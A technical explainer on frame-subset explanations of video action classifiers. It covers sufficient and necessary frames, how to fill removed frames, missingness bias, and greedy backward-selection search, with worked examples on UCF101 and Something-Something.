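# Frame-subset explanations of video classifiers: finding them, reading temporal reliance from them, and checking them

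## What a frame-subset explanation claims

A frame-subset explanation identifies a few frames of a clip that account for a single prediction by a video classifier. Some explanations select frames that keep the classifier confident in its class when all the other frames are removed. Others select frames whose removal makes that confidence collapse. Both kinds describe the classifier, not the filmed event. They identify the moments that drove its output, which may differ from the ones a person would choose.

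In 2018, Brandon Carter and colleagues described "sufficient input subsets" for classifiers of text and images. Price and Damen's *Play Fair* (2020) instead divided a video model's class score among the input frames. Wijayasingha's *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) applied sufficient input subsets to video.

### From frames to class confidence

A seven-second clip at 25 frames per second has 175 frames, but most classifiers use far fewer. A sampling step picks a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, usually 8 or 16, and passes them in order to a neural network. The network computes a raw score for each class. A softmax function then turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. A class's probability is called its class confidence, and the class with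 the highest confidence is the prediction. The network's design usually fixes the number of input frames, so a 16-frame model cannot simply be given three. The next section addresses this problem.

Three families of network recur in this literature. A frame-relation network extracts features from each frame separately, then compares frames in groups. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (Zhou, Andonian and colleagues, 2017), a small network processes sampled pairs of frames, earlier frame first, and a second network turns the summed results into class scores. Groups of three to eight frames have their own networks. A 3D convolutional network slides small learned filters across height, width and time together, so a single filter can respond to a change between neighbouring frames. A video transformer cuts the clip into patches and uses attention, a learned weighting, to add information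 from other places and times to each patch's representation. Wijayasingha tested two 3D convolutional networks, r3d-18 and mc3-18 (which also uses ordinary 2D filters), and two transformers, TimeSformer and V-JEPA 2. TimeSformer takes 8 frames as input, and the other three take 16.

All these designs can register the order of frames, but training does not require them to. It trains a network to produce the right labels from any evidence in the training clips, and test accuracy measures only how often the labels are right. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the problem with a kitchen robot whose classifier recognises the action "put-down plate". The classifier may detect the plate and infer the action from context, or detect the downward movement and infer the object. Classifiers of either kind can have the same accuracy on a balanced test set, but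 the first kind fails when a hand hides the plate, and the second fails when somebody lowers a different object.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar in real models. On a balanced set of clips, classifiers built on the encoders V-JEPA 2.1 and V-JEPA 2 reached 63.6% and 61.6% accuracy. The researchers then replaced every frame of each clip with copies of a single still. The average cosine similarity between the representations of the altered and real clips was 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.343 for V-JEPA 2, a difference that the two-point gap in accuracy did not reveal. These similarities do not measure what the classifiers relied on, because similar representations can produce different predictions.

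The usual worry is that a classifier takes a static shortcut, recognising an action from the look of a scene or object without using its movement. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) found a strong background bias in image-text models and a weaker one in vision-language models that accept several frames. Giving such a model more frames reduced the bias, but adding parameters did not.

### UCF101 and Something-Something

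How well a classifier can do with a static shortcut depends on the dataset. UCF101 (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, including playing the cello, billiards, sumo wrestling and applying lipstick. A cello in the frame is nearly enough to identify cello playing. *Spatio-Temporal Similarity Volume Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition* (2026) looked for classes that are hard to identify from a single frame. It dropped every candidate class on which CLIP, an image-text model, scored 60% or more from one frame. Eight UCF101 classes remained, including breast stroke, front crawl, handstand push-ups and handstand walking. Zhou and colleagues trained their network on UCF101 with the frames in order and again with the frames shuffled, and found no difference in accuracy.

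Something-Something is the usual contrasting dataset. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, asked crowd workers to film themselves acting out caption templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" with objects of their own choice. The same action therefore appears with many different objects, so the object is a weak clue to the action. The researchers also feared that networks would "cheat" by using hand position or camera shake, so they grouped actions that look alike, encouraged workers to perform a whole group with the same object, and added pretended versions of many actions. The second release, Something-Something v2, has 220,847 clips in 174 classes, 22 of which Alrasheed and colleagues count as pretending classes.

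Changing how a network combines its frames shows the contrast between the datasets. Zhou and colleagues tested plain averaging of frame features, which discards order, against their method, which compares frames in order. Switching from averaging to the ordered method raised accuracy from 82.69% to 83.83% on UCF101 and from 19.53% to 34.44% on the first release of Something-Something.

Even so, an action whose name describes a change may be recognizable without seeing that change. Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, showed people clips with the frames shuffled and presented as a slide show, and picked out the classes on which accuracy fell sharply. These were 18 of the 174 Something-Something classes and 32 of the 400 in Kinetics, another large collection of action clips. The threshold was high (a fall of more than 60 percentage points for most of the Something-Something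 classes), so 18 undercounts the classes in which order helps at all. But people could still name many of the remaining actions from shuffled frames. A classifier might too, and only examining it on particular clips can settle whether it does.

### Sufficient, necessary, contributing

This invented example uses a clip of the class "pretending to put something into something", reduced to three frames. The object is outside a bag in frame A, inside it in frame B, and outside again in frame C. The class confidence for each selection of frames is as follows.

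| Frames kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class confidence | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The pattern is plausible. Zhou and colleagues observed that the opening frames of a pretending clip closely resemble the real action, and that only later frames show the action was not completed. Wijayasingha describes an actual clip of this class that V-JEPA 2 mistook for "stuffing something into something". The frames supporting the true label included a late one in which the person takes the object back.

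One can ask which frames suffice. A frame subset is a selection of a clip's frames, kept in their original order while the others are removed. It is a sufficient subset if it keeps class confidence within a set tolerance of the full-clip value. Wijayasingha uses the relative drop,

(full-clip confidence − subset confidence) / full-clip confidence,

and settles on a tolerance of 0.1. For the pretending clip that means a confidence of at least 0.81. B and C together pass, with a drop of 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.06. Every other selection short of the whole clip loses at least 72% of the confidence. Three frames allow eight selections, which one can check by hand; sixteen frames allow 65,536, hence the search procedures of a later section.

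Necessary frames are those whose removal from the full clip lowers the class confidence or changes the predicted class. In practice this test also needs a tolerance, since almost any removal changes the confidence a little. The confidence is still 0.85 without A, but it falls to 0.25 without B and to 0.20 without C, so B and C are each necessary and A is not. Removing C lowers the confidence most, yet the confidence on C alone is only 0.20, so a necessary frame can be far from sufficient.

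Price and Damen address the remaining question of how much each frame contributes. A frame attribution is a number for each frame that states its contribution to the class score. That contribution depends on which other frames are present. B adds 0.05 to the score when added to an empty clip, 0.10 when added to A, and 0.65 when added to C. Giving each frame a single number requires a rule for averaging over such cases, and the best-known rule is the Shapley value. Any averaging rule that treats the frames alike will rank C above B and B above A in this clip, because C never adds less than B in a comparable position, and B never adds less than A. It will also give A a positive value, since A always raises the score slightly. The sufficient subset leaves A out and does not rank B against C.

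Definitions vary between papers, and the choice of definition changes which frames count as necessary or sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of inputs necessary when removing it returns the output to roughly what the model gives with no information. With a margin of 0.05, no single frame of the pretending clip meets that standard. The pair B and C does, because A alone gives 0.10. The pair A and C also does, because B alone gives 0.10, even though A and C together reach only 0.25 and are far from sufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a sufficient reason must preserve the prediction whatever values the other inputs take. Tests on frame subsets normally try only one replacement for the missing frames, so they support a weaker claim.

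Sufficiency, necessity and credit differ even more when frames are near-duplicates. Suppose a second invented clip, of somebody playing the cello, has two almost identical frames, D and E. The classifier's confidence is 0.90 on D alone, on E alone, and on both together. Each frame is therefore a sufficient subset. Neither is necessary, because removing one changes nothing, although removing both destroys the prediction. A fair division of credit gives each frame half. Somebody who removed frames only one at a time would conclude that no frame mattered, while a search that stopped at the first sufficient subset would find D and miss E.

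This redundancy is common in real clips. Wijayasingha found that most sufficient subsets on UCF101 contain a single frame, and that V-JEPA 2 had on average 3.6 separate sufficient subsets per clip on Something-Something v2. If adding frames back to a sufficient subset never changes the prediction, then any set of frames whose removal changes the prediction must include at least one frame from every sufficient subset. Otherwise, a complete sufficient subset would remain and preserve the prediction. In the cello clip, such a set must include both D and E.

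Sometimes adding evidence back to a sufficient subset changes the prediction. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects heart attacks from electrocardiograms. A raised segment in some leads and a lowered segment in the opposing leads tend to occur together, and either alone can preserve the diagnosis. Masking the raised segment flips the prediction, but masking the lowered one does not. The lowered segment is therefore enough alone, but not when everything except the raised segment is added back, so the rest of the recording must count against the diagnosis when the raised segment is missing. Video has the same complication. Price and Damen found frames that lower the score of the correct class, which they call distracting.

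### What the prediction may rely on

Knowing which frames matter still leaves open what the classifier takes from them. Temporal reliance means dependence of a prediction on change, order or timing across frames, beyond what single frames show. It helps to keep four possibilities apart:

- **One frame's content.** The cello is visible, and any frame that shows it will do.
- **A combination of frames.** The classifier needs the object inside the bag in one frame and outside it in another, in whichever order.
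- **Order.** Inside and then outside means pretending; outside and then inside means really putting the object in.
- **Timing or motion.** The speed of a hand, its path, or the interval between two events decides the class.

A combination of frames can matter even if the classifier is not sensitive to change between them, because two frames may each supply weak evidence that adds up. In the pretending clip, the evidence does not appear to simply add up. B alone raises the confidence by 0.05 and C alone by 0.15, so adding the two effects would give the pair a confidence of 0.25. Adding them in log-odds, which suits probabilities better, would give about 0.35. The pair reaches 0.85, so the classifier responds to something that B and C have only together.

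Experiments that disturb the frames separate these possibilities to some extent. Cutting a clip down to one frame removes temporal information, but it also removes the visual content of the other frames. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues chose shuffling because it keeps every image and disturbs only the sequence. Reversal is a narrower change because it keeps neighbouring frames together and alters only their direction. A changed prediction after reversal does not necessarily mean that the classifier recognises the new direction. When Alrasheed and colleagues reversed their clips, the classifier built on the encoder VideoPrism changed its predictions most often, yet it switched least often to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling.

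An encoder's features can also capture the direction of motion better than the order of frames. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the frozen features of several encoders. With the features of one V-JEPA model, the classifiers scored 98.8 on the direction of motion and 80.8 on the direction of time. With those of VideoMAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing masked pixels, they scored 95.7 and 65.1. These scores show what information the features contain, but a particular classifier built on them may not use all of it.

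In the pretending clip, the confidences alone don't establish that the classifier relies on frame order. A and C both show the object outside the bag, so the pairs A, B and B, C have much the same content in opposite orders. Their confidences are 0.20 and 0.85, which suggests reliance on order, but if C also shows a hand drawing back from the bag, the classifier could be responding to the hand. The table has no entry for C shown before B, which would help distinguish these explanations.

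## Removing frames from a fixed-length input

Every confidence in the pretending clip's table, except the one for the whole clip, depends on removing frames. Most video classifiers cannot represent a missing frame. A 16-frame network takes a block of pixel values with 16 time positions, and every position must be filled. "Without frame 5" could mean a 15-frame clip, which the network was not trained on and often not designed for. It could also mean a 16-frame clip with something else in the fifth position, in which case the class confidence depends on the replacement.

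*MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) requires that the substitute for a removed frame leak no information about that frame and keep the input close to the kind of clip on which the network was trained. These requirements conflict, since a black frame leaks nothing but rarely occurs in ordinary video, while the removed frame itself would look natural but leak everything.

### Classifiers that accept shorter clips

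Price and Damen avoid the need for substitutes for removed frames by explaining classifiers that accept any number of frames. One of these, a Temporal Segment Network, scores each frame separately and averages the results, so a frame can be removed by averaging over the others. Because averaging ignores frame order, this network is poorly suited to studying temporal reliance.

Their main classifier is a frame-relation network, which does compare frames in order. They trained eight small networks, one for each clip length from one frame to eight, on features that an existing network had extracted from each frame. For a clip X of up to eight frames, the combined "multi-scale" score is

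f_ms(X) = average over s = 1, …, |X| of [average of f_s(X′) over all subsets X′ of s frames],

where |X| is the number of frames in X and f_s is the network for s frames. Suppose the confidences for the pretending clip came from three such networks. The single frames average 0.13, the pairs average 0.43, and the full clip gets 0.90, so the multi-scale score for the full clip is the average of these three numbers, about 0.49. An empty clip needs a score too, and Price and Damen use each class's share of the training set.

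Wijayasingha objects, in both *Sufficient Frame Subsets* and *MoCKEFA*, that this method explains the multi-scale model and not the original one. The two can differ widely, as in the example, where the three-frame network gives 0.90 and the multi-scale model gives 0.49. The objection does not apply when the multi-scale model is the one in use, as it is for Price and Damen, who use the same networks for prediction and explanation. But somebody who wants to explain an existing r3d-18 or V-JEPA 2 would have to train a replacement first. The construction also works best when a network extracts features from each frame separately. A 3D convolutional network mixes neighbouring frames from its first layers on, so it has no single-frame features to delete.

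Transformers allow another way to remove parts of an input, at least for images. Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, deleted image regions by dropping their tokens, the representations of individual patches. The network then processed fewer patches and needed no substitute for the missing ones. The video equivalent is to drop every token of a frame, but some video transformers use patches that span two frames, so they cannot drop just one. Results on image classifiers also don't establish how well video classifiers tolerate this.

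### What each fill-in puts in the clip

If the clip must keep its length, the removed frames must be replaced with something, called the fill-in. For example, in an invented eight-frame clip, a ball rolls from left to right one step per frame, so each frame's number is also the ball's position. The explanation keeps frames 2, 5 and 7 (in bold) and removes the rest.

| Fill-in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
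|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original clip) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Forward fill | 2 | **2** | 2 | 2 | **5** | 5 | **7** | 7 |
| Fill from the future | 2 | **2** | 5 | 5 | **5** | 7 | **7** | 7 |
| Zero frames | black | **2** | black | black | **5** | black | **7** | black |
| Mean frames | mean | **2** | mean | mean | **5** | mean | **7** | mean |
| Pixel interpolation | 2 | **2** | 2–5 blend | 2–5 blend | **5** | 5–7 blend | **7** | 7 |
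| Generated frames | new 1 | **2** | new 3 | new 4 | **5** | new 6 | **7** | new 8 |

Forward fill replaces each removed frame with the nearest earlier kept frame, or the nearest later one if no earlier frame remains. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues repeated the previous frame to "freeze" parts of a clip in *Interpreting video features* (2020), and Wijayasingha later used forward fill to find sufficient subsets. Forward fill keeps frames in order and shows only real frames from the same clip. But in the filled clip, the ball sits still for four frames, jumps three steps, pauses, jumps two steps and stops. A network might respond to the stillness or treat the jumps as fast motion.

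Forward fill also changes how long each kept frame lasts. Frame 2 occupies half of the filled clip, including a position before its own. Removing frame 5 too changes positions 5 and 6 to frame 2. The resulting fall in confidence reflects the combined effect of losing frame 5's picture, a longer freeze and a bigger jump. When no frames remain, forward fill has nothing to copy, so the confidence of an empty clip must be defined separately.

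Filling from the future uses the nearest later kept frame, so the ball jumps earlier. Wijayasingha's *MoCKEFA* also tries combinations of past and future filling. "Mid" fills the first half of a gap from the past and the second half from the future, while "random" switches at a random point. "Late" runs the network on both the past-filled and future-filled clips and averages the outputs.

Zero frames are black, so they contain no information about the removed pictures. But they make the filled clip cut between black and picture six times, whereas the picture changes only twice under forward fill. In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) removed regions of video with a Gaussian blur instead of black, because covering any region with black added so much noise that the networks could not identify a class. Blurring an entire frame would remove less information than it seems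 to, because a blurred swimming pool is still a large blue area, which may be enough for a static shortcut.

A network that handles black patches in images well may not handle whole black frames well. *VideoCanvas* (2025) tested two video autoencoders, networks that compress a clip and then reconstruct it. Both reconstructed images well when roughly half the pixels were set to zero, but reconstruction quality fell dramatically when most frames of a clip were entirely zero. These autoencoders are parts of video generators, not classifiers, so the result only suggests that classifiers might have a similar problem.

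Wijayasingha computes a mean frame by averaging the frames that remain. In the example, this would fill every gap with the same background and three faint balls. Pixel interpolation blends the kept frames on either side of a gap, so the frames it puts in positions 3 and 4 each show a faint ball at position 2 and another at position 5. Neither method puts a ball at position 3, where it was in the removed frame.

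An interpolation tool that estimates motion can restore the frames that the explanation claims to have removed. Given a ball at positions 2 and 5, it can draw the ball at 3 and 4. Wijayasingha noticed this with a clip of a person's hand and a ball, and rejected interpolation for that reason. If the classifier can work out the missing positions itself, Wijayasingha argues, its confidence will barely change and the frame rightly gets a low importance. With an external tool, the confidence may stay high because the tool supplied something that the classifier could not.

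Replacing removed frames with generated ones carries the same risk, and the generative model also needs enough of the original clip to work from. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) compared three ways of replacing missing pixels in images. The generative network introduced visible artefacts when 90% of the image was missing. An explanation that keeps one frame of 16 removes a larger share of its input, 94% of the clip.

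### Errors from unnatural inputs

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show how a fill-in can corrupt an explanation. Their image classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction flipped to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. An explanation built from such predictions would treat the irrelevant parts as important to the diagnosis.

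They call this systematic distortion missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs. If p(c) is the share of altered inputs assigned to class c and q(c) is the share of clean ones, the bias is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)],

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares match. A classifier that splits clean inputs evenly between two classes but assigns 80% of the altered ones to the first has a bias of 0.19, using natural logarithms.

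The same calculation works for clips with randomly removed frames, but the resulting measure can count a correct response as bias. For example, when clips of people pretending to do an action lose their last frames, a good classifier should predict the real action more often. The measure can also miss errors that cancel out across classes.

Some remedies retrain the network on altered inputs or change its design, but Sridhar and colleagues leave it unchanged and correct its raw scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit the formula so that predictions on altered inputs match the network's predictions on clean ones. The bias grows with the amount removed, so they recommend a separate correction for each removal rate. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, but they did not test it on video. They warn of overfitting when there are many classes, and with the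 174 classes of Something-Something v2, a full matrix W and vector b have 30,450 parameters. The correction also assumes that removal should not change the prediction. Applied to pretending clips, it might learn to raise the score of "pretending" whenever frames are missing, and so hide a real dependence on the last frames. Like the multi-scale model, a corrected classifier is also not exactly the one being explained.

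*What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) is the main attempt, for video, to separate the effect of an unnatural input from the effect of lost evidence. It studies C3D, a 3D convolutional network that takes 16 frames, and replaces each clip with 16 copies of a single frame. The drop in accuracy could come from the loss of motion, the strangeness of a frozen clip, or an unlucky choice of frame.

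To make the input less unusual for C3D, they trained a second network, without class labels, to turn one frame into a 16-frame clip whose internal features in C3D resembled those of the real clip. At test time, this network received one frame and no other information about the clip's motion. To reduce the risk of choosing a poor frame, they tried different frames and kept the one that gave C3D its highest confidence in any class.

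| | UCF101 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original 16 frames | 79% | 47% |
| Accuracy on one frame repeated | 54% | 31% |
| Recovered by generating motion | about 16 points | about 6 points |
| Recovered by choosing the frame | about 4 points | about 4 points |
| Remaining gap | 6 points | 5 points |

The figures are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy loss on UCF101 came from the unnatural input. If so, treating the full 25-point loss as the value of motion would overestimate it about fourfold. For around 40% of UCF101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes, accuracy on the generated clips was within one percentage point of the original. Among the UCF101 classes, accuracy depended on the clip's own motion least for "walking with a dog" and most for push-ups.

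However, the 16 points probably overstate the harm from freezing. The generator had learned what usually moves in such scenes, and for a juggler it drew movement around the person. C3D may have used that movement as evidence for juggling. The remaining gap is therefore an upper limit only on what C3D gained from motion that a single frame could not predict. C3D may still have relied on predictable motion.

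Huang and colleagues also used the true label when choosing frames. On Kinetics, clips generated from these frames scored 11 points higher than the original clips, but the researchers could see nothing special in the frames. They suspected an effect similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a network. A search through many altered clips may also find frames that raise confidence for reasons viewers would not recognise.

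Price and Damen cite this study as a reason not to duplicate frames. Wijayasingha replies that his method does not duplicate them indiscriminately, because backward selection removes at each step the frame whose loss lowers confidence least. This should avoid the most damaging freezes. It could also favour freezes that happen to push the network towards the class, and one could not tell the difference from the confidence alone.

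### Two comparisons of fill-ins

Wijayasingha's *Sufficient Frame Subsets* uses two metrics to measure how much each fill-in changes a network's behaviour. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) compares the class probabilities before filling, P, with those after, Q. It equals ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M is the average of P and Q. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of the clips' embeddings, the lists of numbers the network computes before its class scores. Lower values of either metric mean less change. All values here are multiplied by 10,000. The networks are mc3-18 for UCF101 and V-JEPA 2 for Something-Something v2.

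| Fill-in | JS, UCF101 | JS, Something-Something v2 | MMD, UCF101 | MMD, Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past (forward fill) | 3.6 | 107.6 | 0.04 | 12.3 |
| Future | 3.7 | 116.3 | 0.04 | 14.2 |
| Pixel interpolation | 4.2 | 143.6 | 0.13 | 20.6 |
| Zero | 10.6 | 189.7 | 5.09 | 19.9 |
| Mean | 10.9 | 187.4 | 5.59 | 20.5 |

For scale, a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 in a two-class problem gives a divergence of about 100 in these units, using natural logarithms. Filling with zeros changes the probabilities about three times as much as forward fill on UCF101, and 1.8 times as much on Something-Something v2. The effect of forward fill is 30 times larger on Something-Something v2 than on UCF101. Greater reliance on motion would explain that difference, but the two datasets also have different networks, so this comparison cannot separate the causes.

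In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha first condensed each clip into groups of adjacent frames, with each group represented by copies of one frame, then removed a random group and filled the gap. Wijayasingha measured the average Euclidean distance (L2) and the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between embeddings, using an R3D model for UCF101 and a V-JEPA model for Something-Something v2.

| Fill-in | L2, UCF101 | L2, Something-Something v2 | KL, UCF101 | KL, Something-Something v2 |
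|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past (forward fill) | 0.00877 | 0.01174 | 0.04182 | 0.01396 |
| Future | 0.00875 | 0.01168 | 0.04164 | 0.01321 |
| Mid | 0.00872 | 0.01174 | 0.04137 | 0.01369 |
| Random | 0.00870 | 0.01169 | 0.04124 | 0.01354 |
| Late | 0.00867 | 0.01175 | 0.04116 | 0.01400 |
| Zero | 0.01212 | 0.01425 | 0.08637 | 0.01800 |

In both comparisons, copying a nearby frame disturbs a network less than inserting black frames. But on Something-Something v2, copying a past frame changes the network's behaviour less than copying a future one in the first comparison and more in the second. The differences between the copying methods are mostly tiny, so there is no good reason to make either direction the default.

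A small change can mean that the fill-in caused no artificial disturbance or that it put the removed evidence back into the clip, so these numbers don't prove that copying is neutral either. A fill-in that restored the removed frames would get the best possible score, zero, on every measure in both tables. Copying puts evidence back when neighbouring frames are near-duplicates, as when forward fill replaces E with D in the cello clip.

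A better test would use clips in which the researcher knows which frames matter, for instance because the training data contained an artificial cue in only one frame. A good fill-in should change the output a lot when it replaces the frame with the cue and very little when it replaces the other frames. The two comparisons average over removed frames without separating these two cases.

### Using two fill-ins

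Since no fill-in is known to be neutral, the safest rule is to produce the explanation under two fill-ins that fail in different ways and report what holds under both. Past and future fill both freeze the clip, so when a subset passes under both, the classifier's confidence could still come from the freezing. Sometimes the two methods produce the same input. In the pretending clip, keeping B and C gives B, B, C under either method, because the only removed frame comes first.

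Forward fill and zero frames make a more informative pair, because forward fill may leak evidence, while zero frames leak none but look unnatural. If the clip (black, B, C) gets a confidence of 0.83, it exceeds the 0.81 required at a tolerance of 0.1, so B and C are sufficient under both fill-ins. If it gets 0.40, the black frame may have disturbed the network, or the second copy of B may have raised the confidence under forward fill. The result should then be reported as "sufficient under forward fill", with both confidences.

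Besides retesting the first subset with the second fill-in, it is worth rerunning the whole search with that fill-in, because it may find a different subset. For frame attributions, the equivalent is to report which frames keep their sign and rank.

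## Finding a small set of frames that keeps the prediction

Once the fill-in is fixed, each selection of frames has one class confidence, so finding a sufficient subset becomes a search problem. Carter, Mueller and colleagues introduced the usual search method in *What made you do this?* (2019). They applied it to words, DNA bases and pixels, but it also works for frames because it needs only an input with separate parts and a classifier that returns a number.

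Carter and colleagues look for a collection of non-overlapping subsets of the input. Each subset must be sufficient, meaning that it alone gives a confidence at or above a threshold, and minimal, meaning that no smaller selection from it reaches the threshold. The collection must also be complete, so that removing all its subsets from the input brings the confidence below the threshold.

Their threshold is a fixed number, such as 0.7 for handwritten digits. Wijayasingha, who brought the search to video, uses the relative drop with a tolerance of 0.1, so the threshold is 0.81 for the pretending clip but 0.45 for a clip with a full confidence of 0.50. A relative threshold also allows a search for subsets that support a class the classifier rejected. The threshold can then be very low. For a class with a confidence of 0.09, it is only 0.081.

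### Backward selection

Backward selection starts with the whole clip. It tries removing each frame in turn, then permanently removes the one whose absence leaves the classifier's confidence highest. It repeats this until no frames are left. The order of removal ranks the frames from most to least expendable.

The next stage starts with the last remaining frame and restores frames in reverse order of removal until the confidence reaches the threshold. These frames form a sufficient subset. The search then sets them aside and repeats both stages on the rest of the clip, until the confidence on all the leftover frames together is below the threshold.

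For the pretending clip, the whole search takes a few lines:

| Step | Confidences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of A, B, C | B, C: 0.85; A, C: 0.25; A, B: 0.20 | Remove A |
| Remove one of B, C | C: 0.20; B: 0.10 | Remove B |
| Rebuild from C | C: 0.20 | Below 0.81, so add B |
| Continue rebuilding | B, C: 0.85 | Drop of 5.6%, so stop |
| Test the remaining frame | A: 0.10 | Below 0.81, so end the search |

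The search returns a single subset, B and C. With a tolerance of 0.05, the threshold would be 0.855 and the search would return the whole clip.

Continuing to remove frames after the confidence falls below the threshold can lead to a smaller set, because the confidence can recover. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9. Stopping at the first fall below 0.7 would have left a large set of pixels with a confidence of 0.700, while the full pass found a much smaller set with a confidence of 0.704.

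They also prefer removing parts to adding them, because backward selection evaluates each part together with the others that remain. Suppose frames B and C each had a confidence of only 0.05 alone, with the rest of the pretending clip's table unchanged. A forward search would start with A, the best single frame, then add C and then B, ending with the whole clip. Backward selection would still remove A first and find B and C.

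A simpler approach is to rank the parts with an attribution method and keep the top few. Carter and colleagues tried this on beer reviews with several attribution methods. When they kept only as many top-ranked words as their own subsets contained, the selections often fell far short of the threshold. Adding words until the selections reached it made them significantly longer.

The cost of one pass is easy to calculate. With 16 frames, the classifier evaluates 16 possible removals, then 15, and so on down to 2, since the last frame involves no choice:

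16 + 15 + … + 2 = 135.

Wijayasingha gives this same number, compared with 65,536 possible selections. Rebuilding needs no new evaluations if the program has stored the confidences. The evaluations within a step are independent, so a graphics card can run them together, and only the 15 steps have to run one after another. Finding more subsets takes more evaluations, but each pass is shorter than the last. If every subset had three frames, four passes would start with 16, 13, 10 and 7 frames and take 135 + 90 + 54 + 27 = 306 evaluations, plus one after each pass to test the remaining frames.

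### What the search can miss

Backward selection guarantees that no single frame can be dropped from a subset it returns. After reaching that subset, the search tried removing each remaining frame in turn and kept the best result. Since that result was below the threshold, all the others were too.

But removing two frames at once may still keep the confidence above the threshold. Suppose that a clip has three frames, P, Q and R, with a full confidence of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.81. The confidence is 0.60 for P and Q, 0.50 for P and R, and 0.40 for Q and R. For single frames, it is 0.30 for P, 0.20 for Q and 0.85 for R. The search removes R first, because P and Q make the best pair, and then removes Q. Rebuilding from P restores the whole clip, even though R alone passes the threshold. This could happen under forward fill if R is a typical picture of the action, and the classifier gives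 the action high confidence when R fills the clip but not when the clip jumps to R from another scene.

The missing property is monotonicity, which means that adding a frame never lowers the classifier's confidence. If confidence were monotone, a subset that lost the prediction whenever any single frame was removed would also lose it whenever several were removed, so the subset would be minimal. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that explanations of single predictions lack this property, so greedy removal does not always end in a minimal subset. Averaging over a whole dataset restores monotonicity, but it produces one set of time positions for all clips, which does little to explain why the classifier labelled a particular clip as it did.

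A minimal subset need not be the smallest one. A clip could have a minimal subset of three frames and a single frame elsewhere that suffices. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest subset that preserves a neural network's prediction under a fixed fill-in is NP-complete. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for such problems grows faster than any polynomial in the input size. They also proved that approximating the smallest subset is hard. For an input with n parts, the whole input is at most n times as large as the smallest subset, but guaranteeing an answer within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any small positive ε, is NP-hard.

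These results concern growing inputs, but a 16-frame clip is small enough to search exhaustively. At 200 evaluations a second, testing all 65,536 selections of frames would take about five and a half minutes per clip. That is too slow for a whole dataset but practical for a few dozen clips, which is enough to estimate how often backward selection misses a smaller subset. An 8-frame model such as TimeSformer has only 255 non-empty selections, so there is little reason to use a greedy search.

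The completeness test can also miss sufficient subsets. Carter and colleagues say that no sufficient subset remains outside their collection, but the search tests the leftover frames only as a whole. If some of those frames lower the confidence, others among them may still suffice. Suppose a shot of the audience, F, comes between the near-identical frames D and E of the cello clip. The whole clip has a confidence of 0.90, and so do D and E, separately and together. Either of them combined with F has only 0.50. The search removes F, then E, and returns D. It then tests F and E together, gets 0.50, and stops without testing E alone.

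One remedy is to run backward selection on the remainder even after it has failed the test. In this example, that would remove F and find E. Another is to check every non-empty subset of the remainder, which takes 1,023 evaluations for ten frames.

Because the subsets must share no frames, the search also misses combinations that overlap. If the pretending clip had a second late frame, C′, that worked as well with B as C does, the search would set aside B and C, leaving no B to pair with C′. *Beam search* avoids this by developing several candidates at once. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) uses it to find minimal sufficient sets of image patches. It first narrows the choice to patches that an attention map marks as relevant, then keeps a fixed number of distinct sets at every step. A version for frames that kept the five best sets could grow them from one frame to four in at most 16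 + 75 + 70 + 65 = 226 evaluations. Like a forward search, though, it could discard frames that are useful only in combination.

When several frames tie as the most expendable, the rule for choosing which to remove can create patterns that have nothing to do with the classifier. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the pixels that one image network needed, and the results clustered along the bottom edge because of how their program broke ties. A program that always removes the earliest of the tied frames would similarly tend to keep frames from the end of a clip, and a reader might conclude that the classifier relies on how actions finish. Breaking ties at random removes this pattern.

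The original search deliberately returns nothing if the classifier reaches the threshold on a fully masked input, because the decision is then a kind of default that no part of the input explains. This check works with black frames but not with forward fill, which needs at least one frame to copy. With forward fill, a default prediction would instead appear as many single-frame subsets. Sixteen such subsets in one clip could mean that every frame shows a cello, or that the classifier gives this class to almost any still picture. Running the classifier on frames from unrelated clips would distinguish the two.

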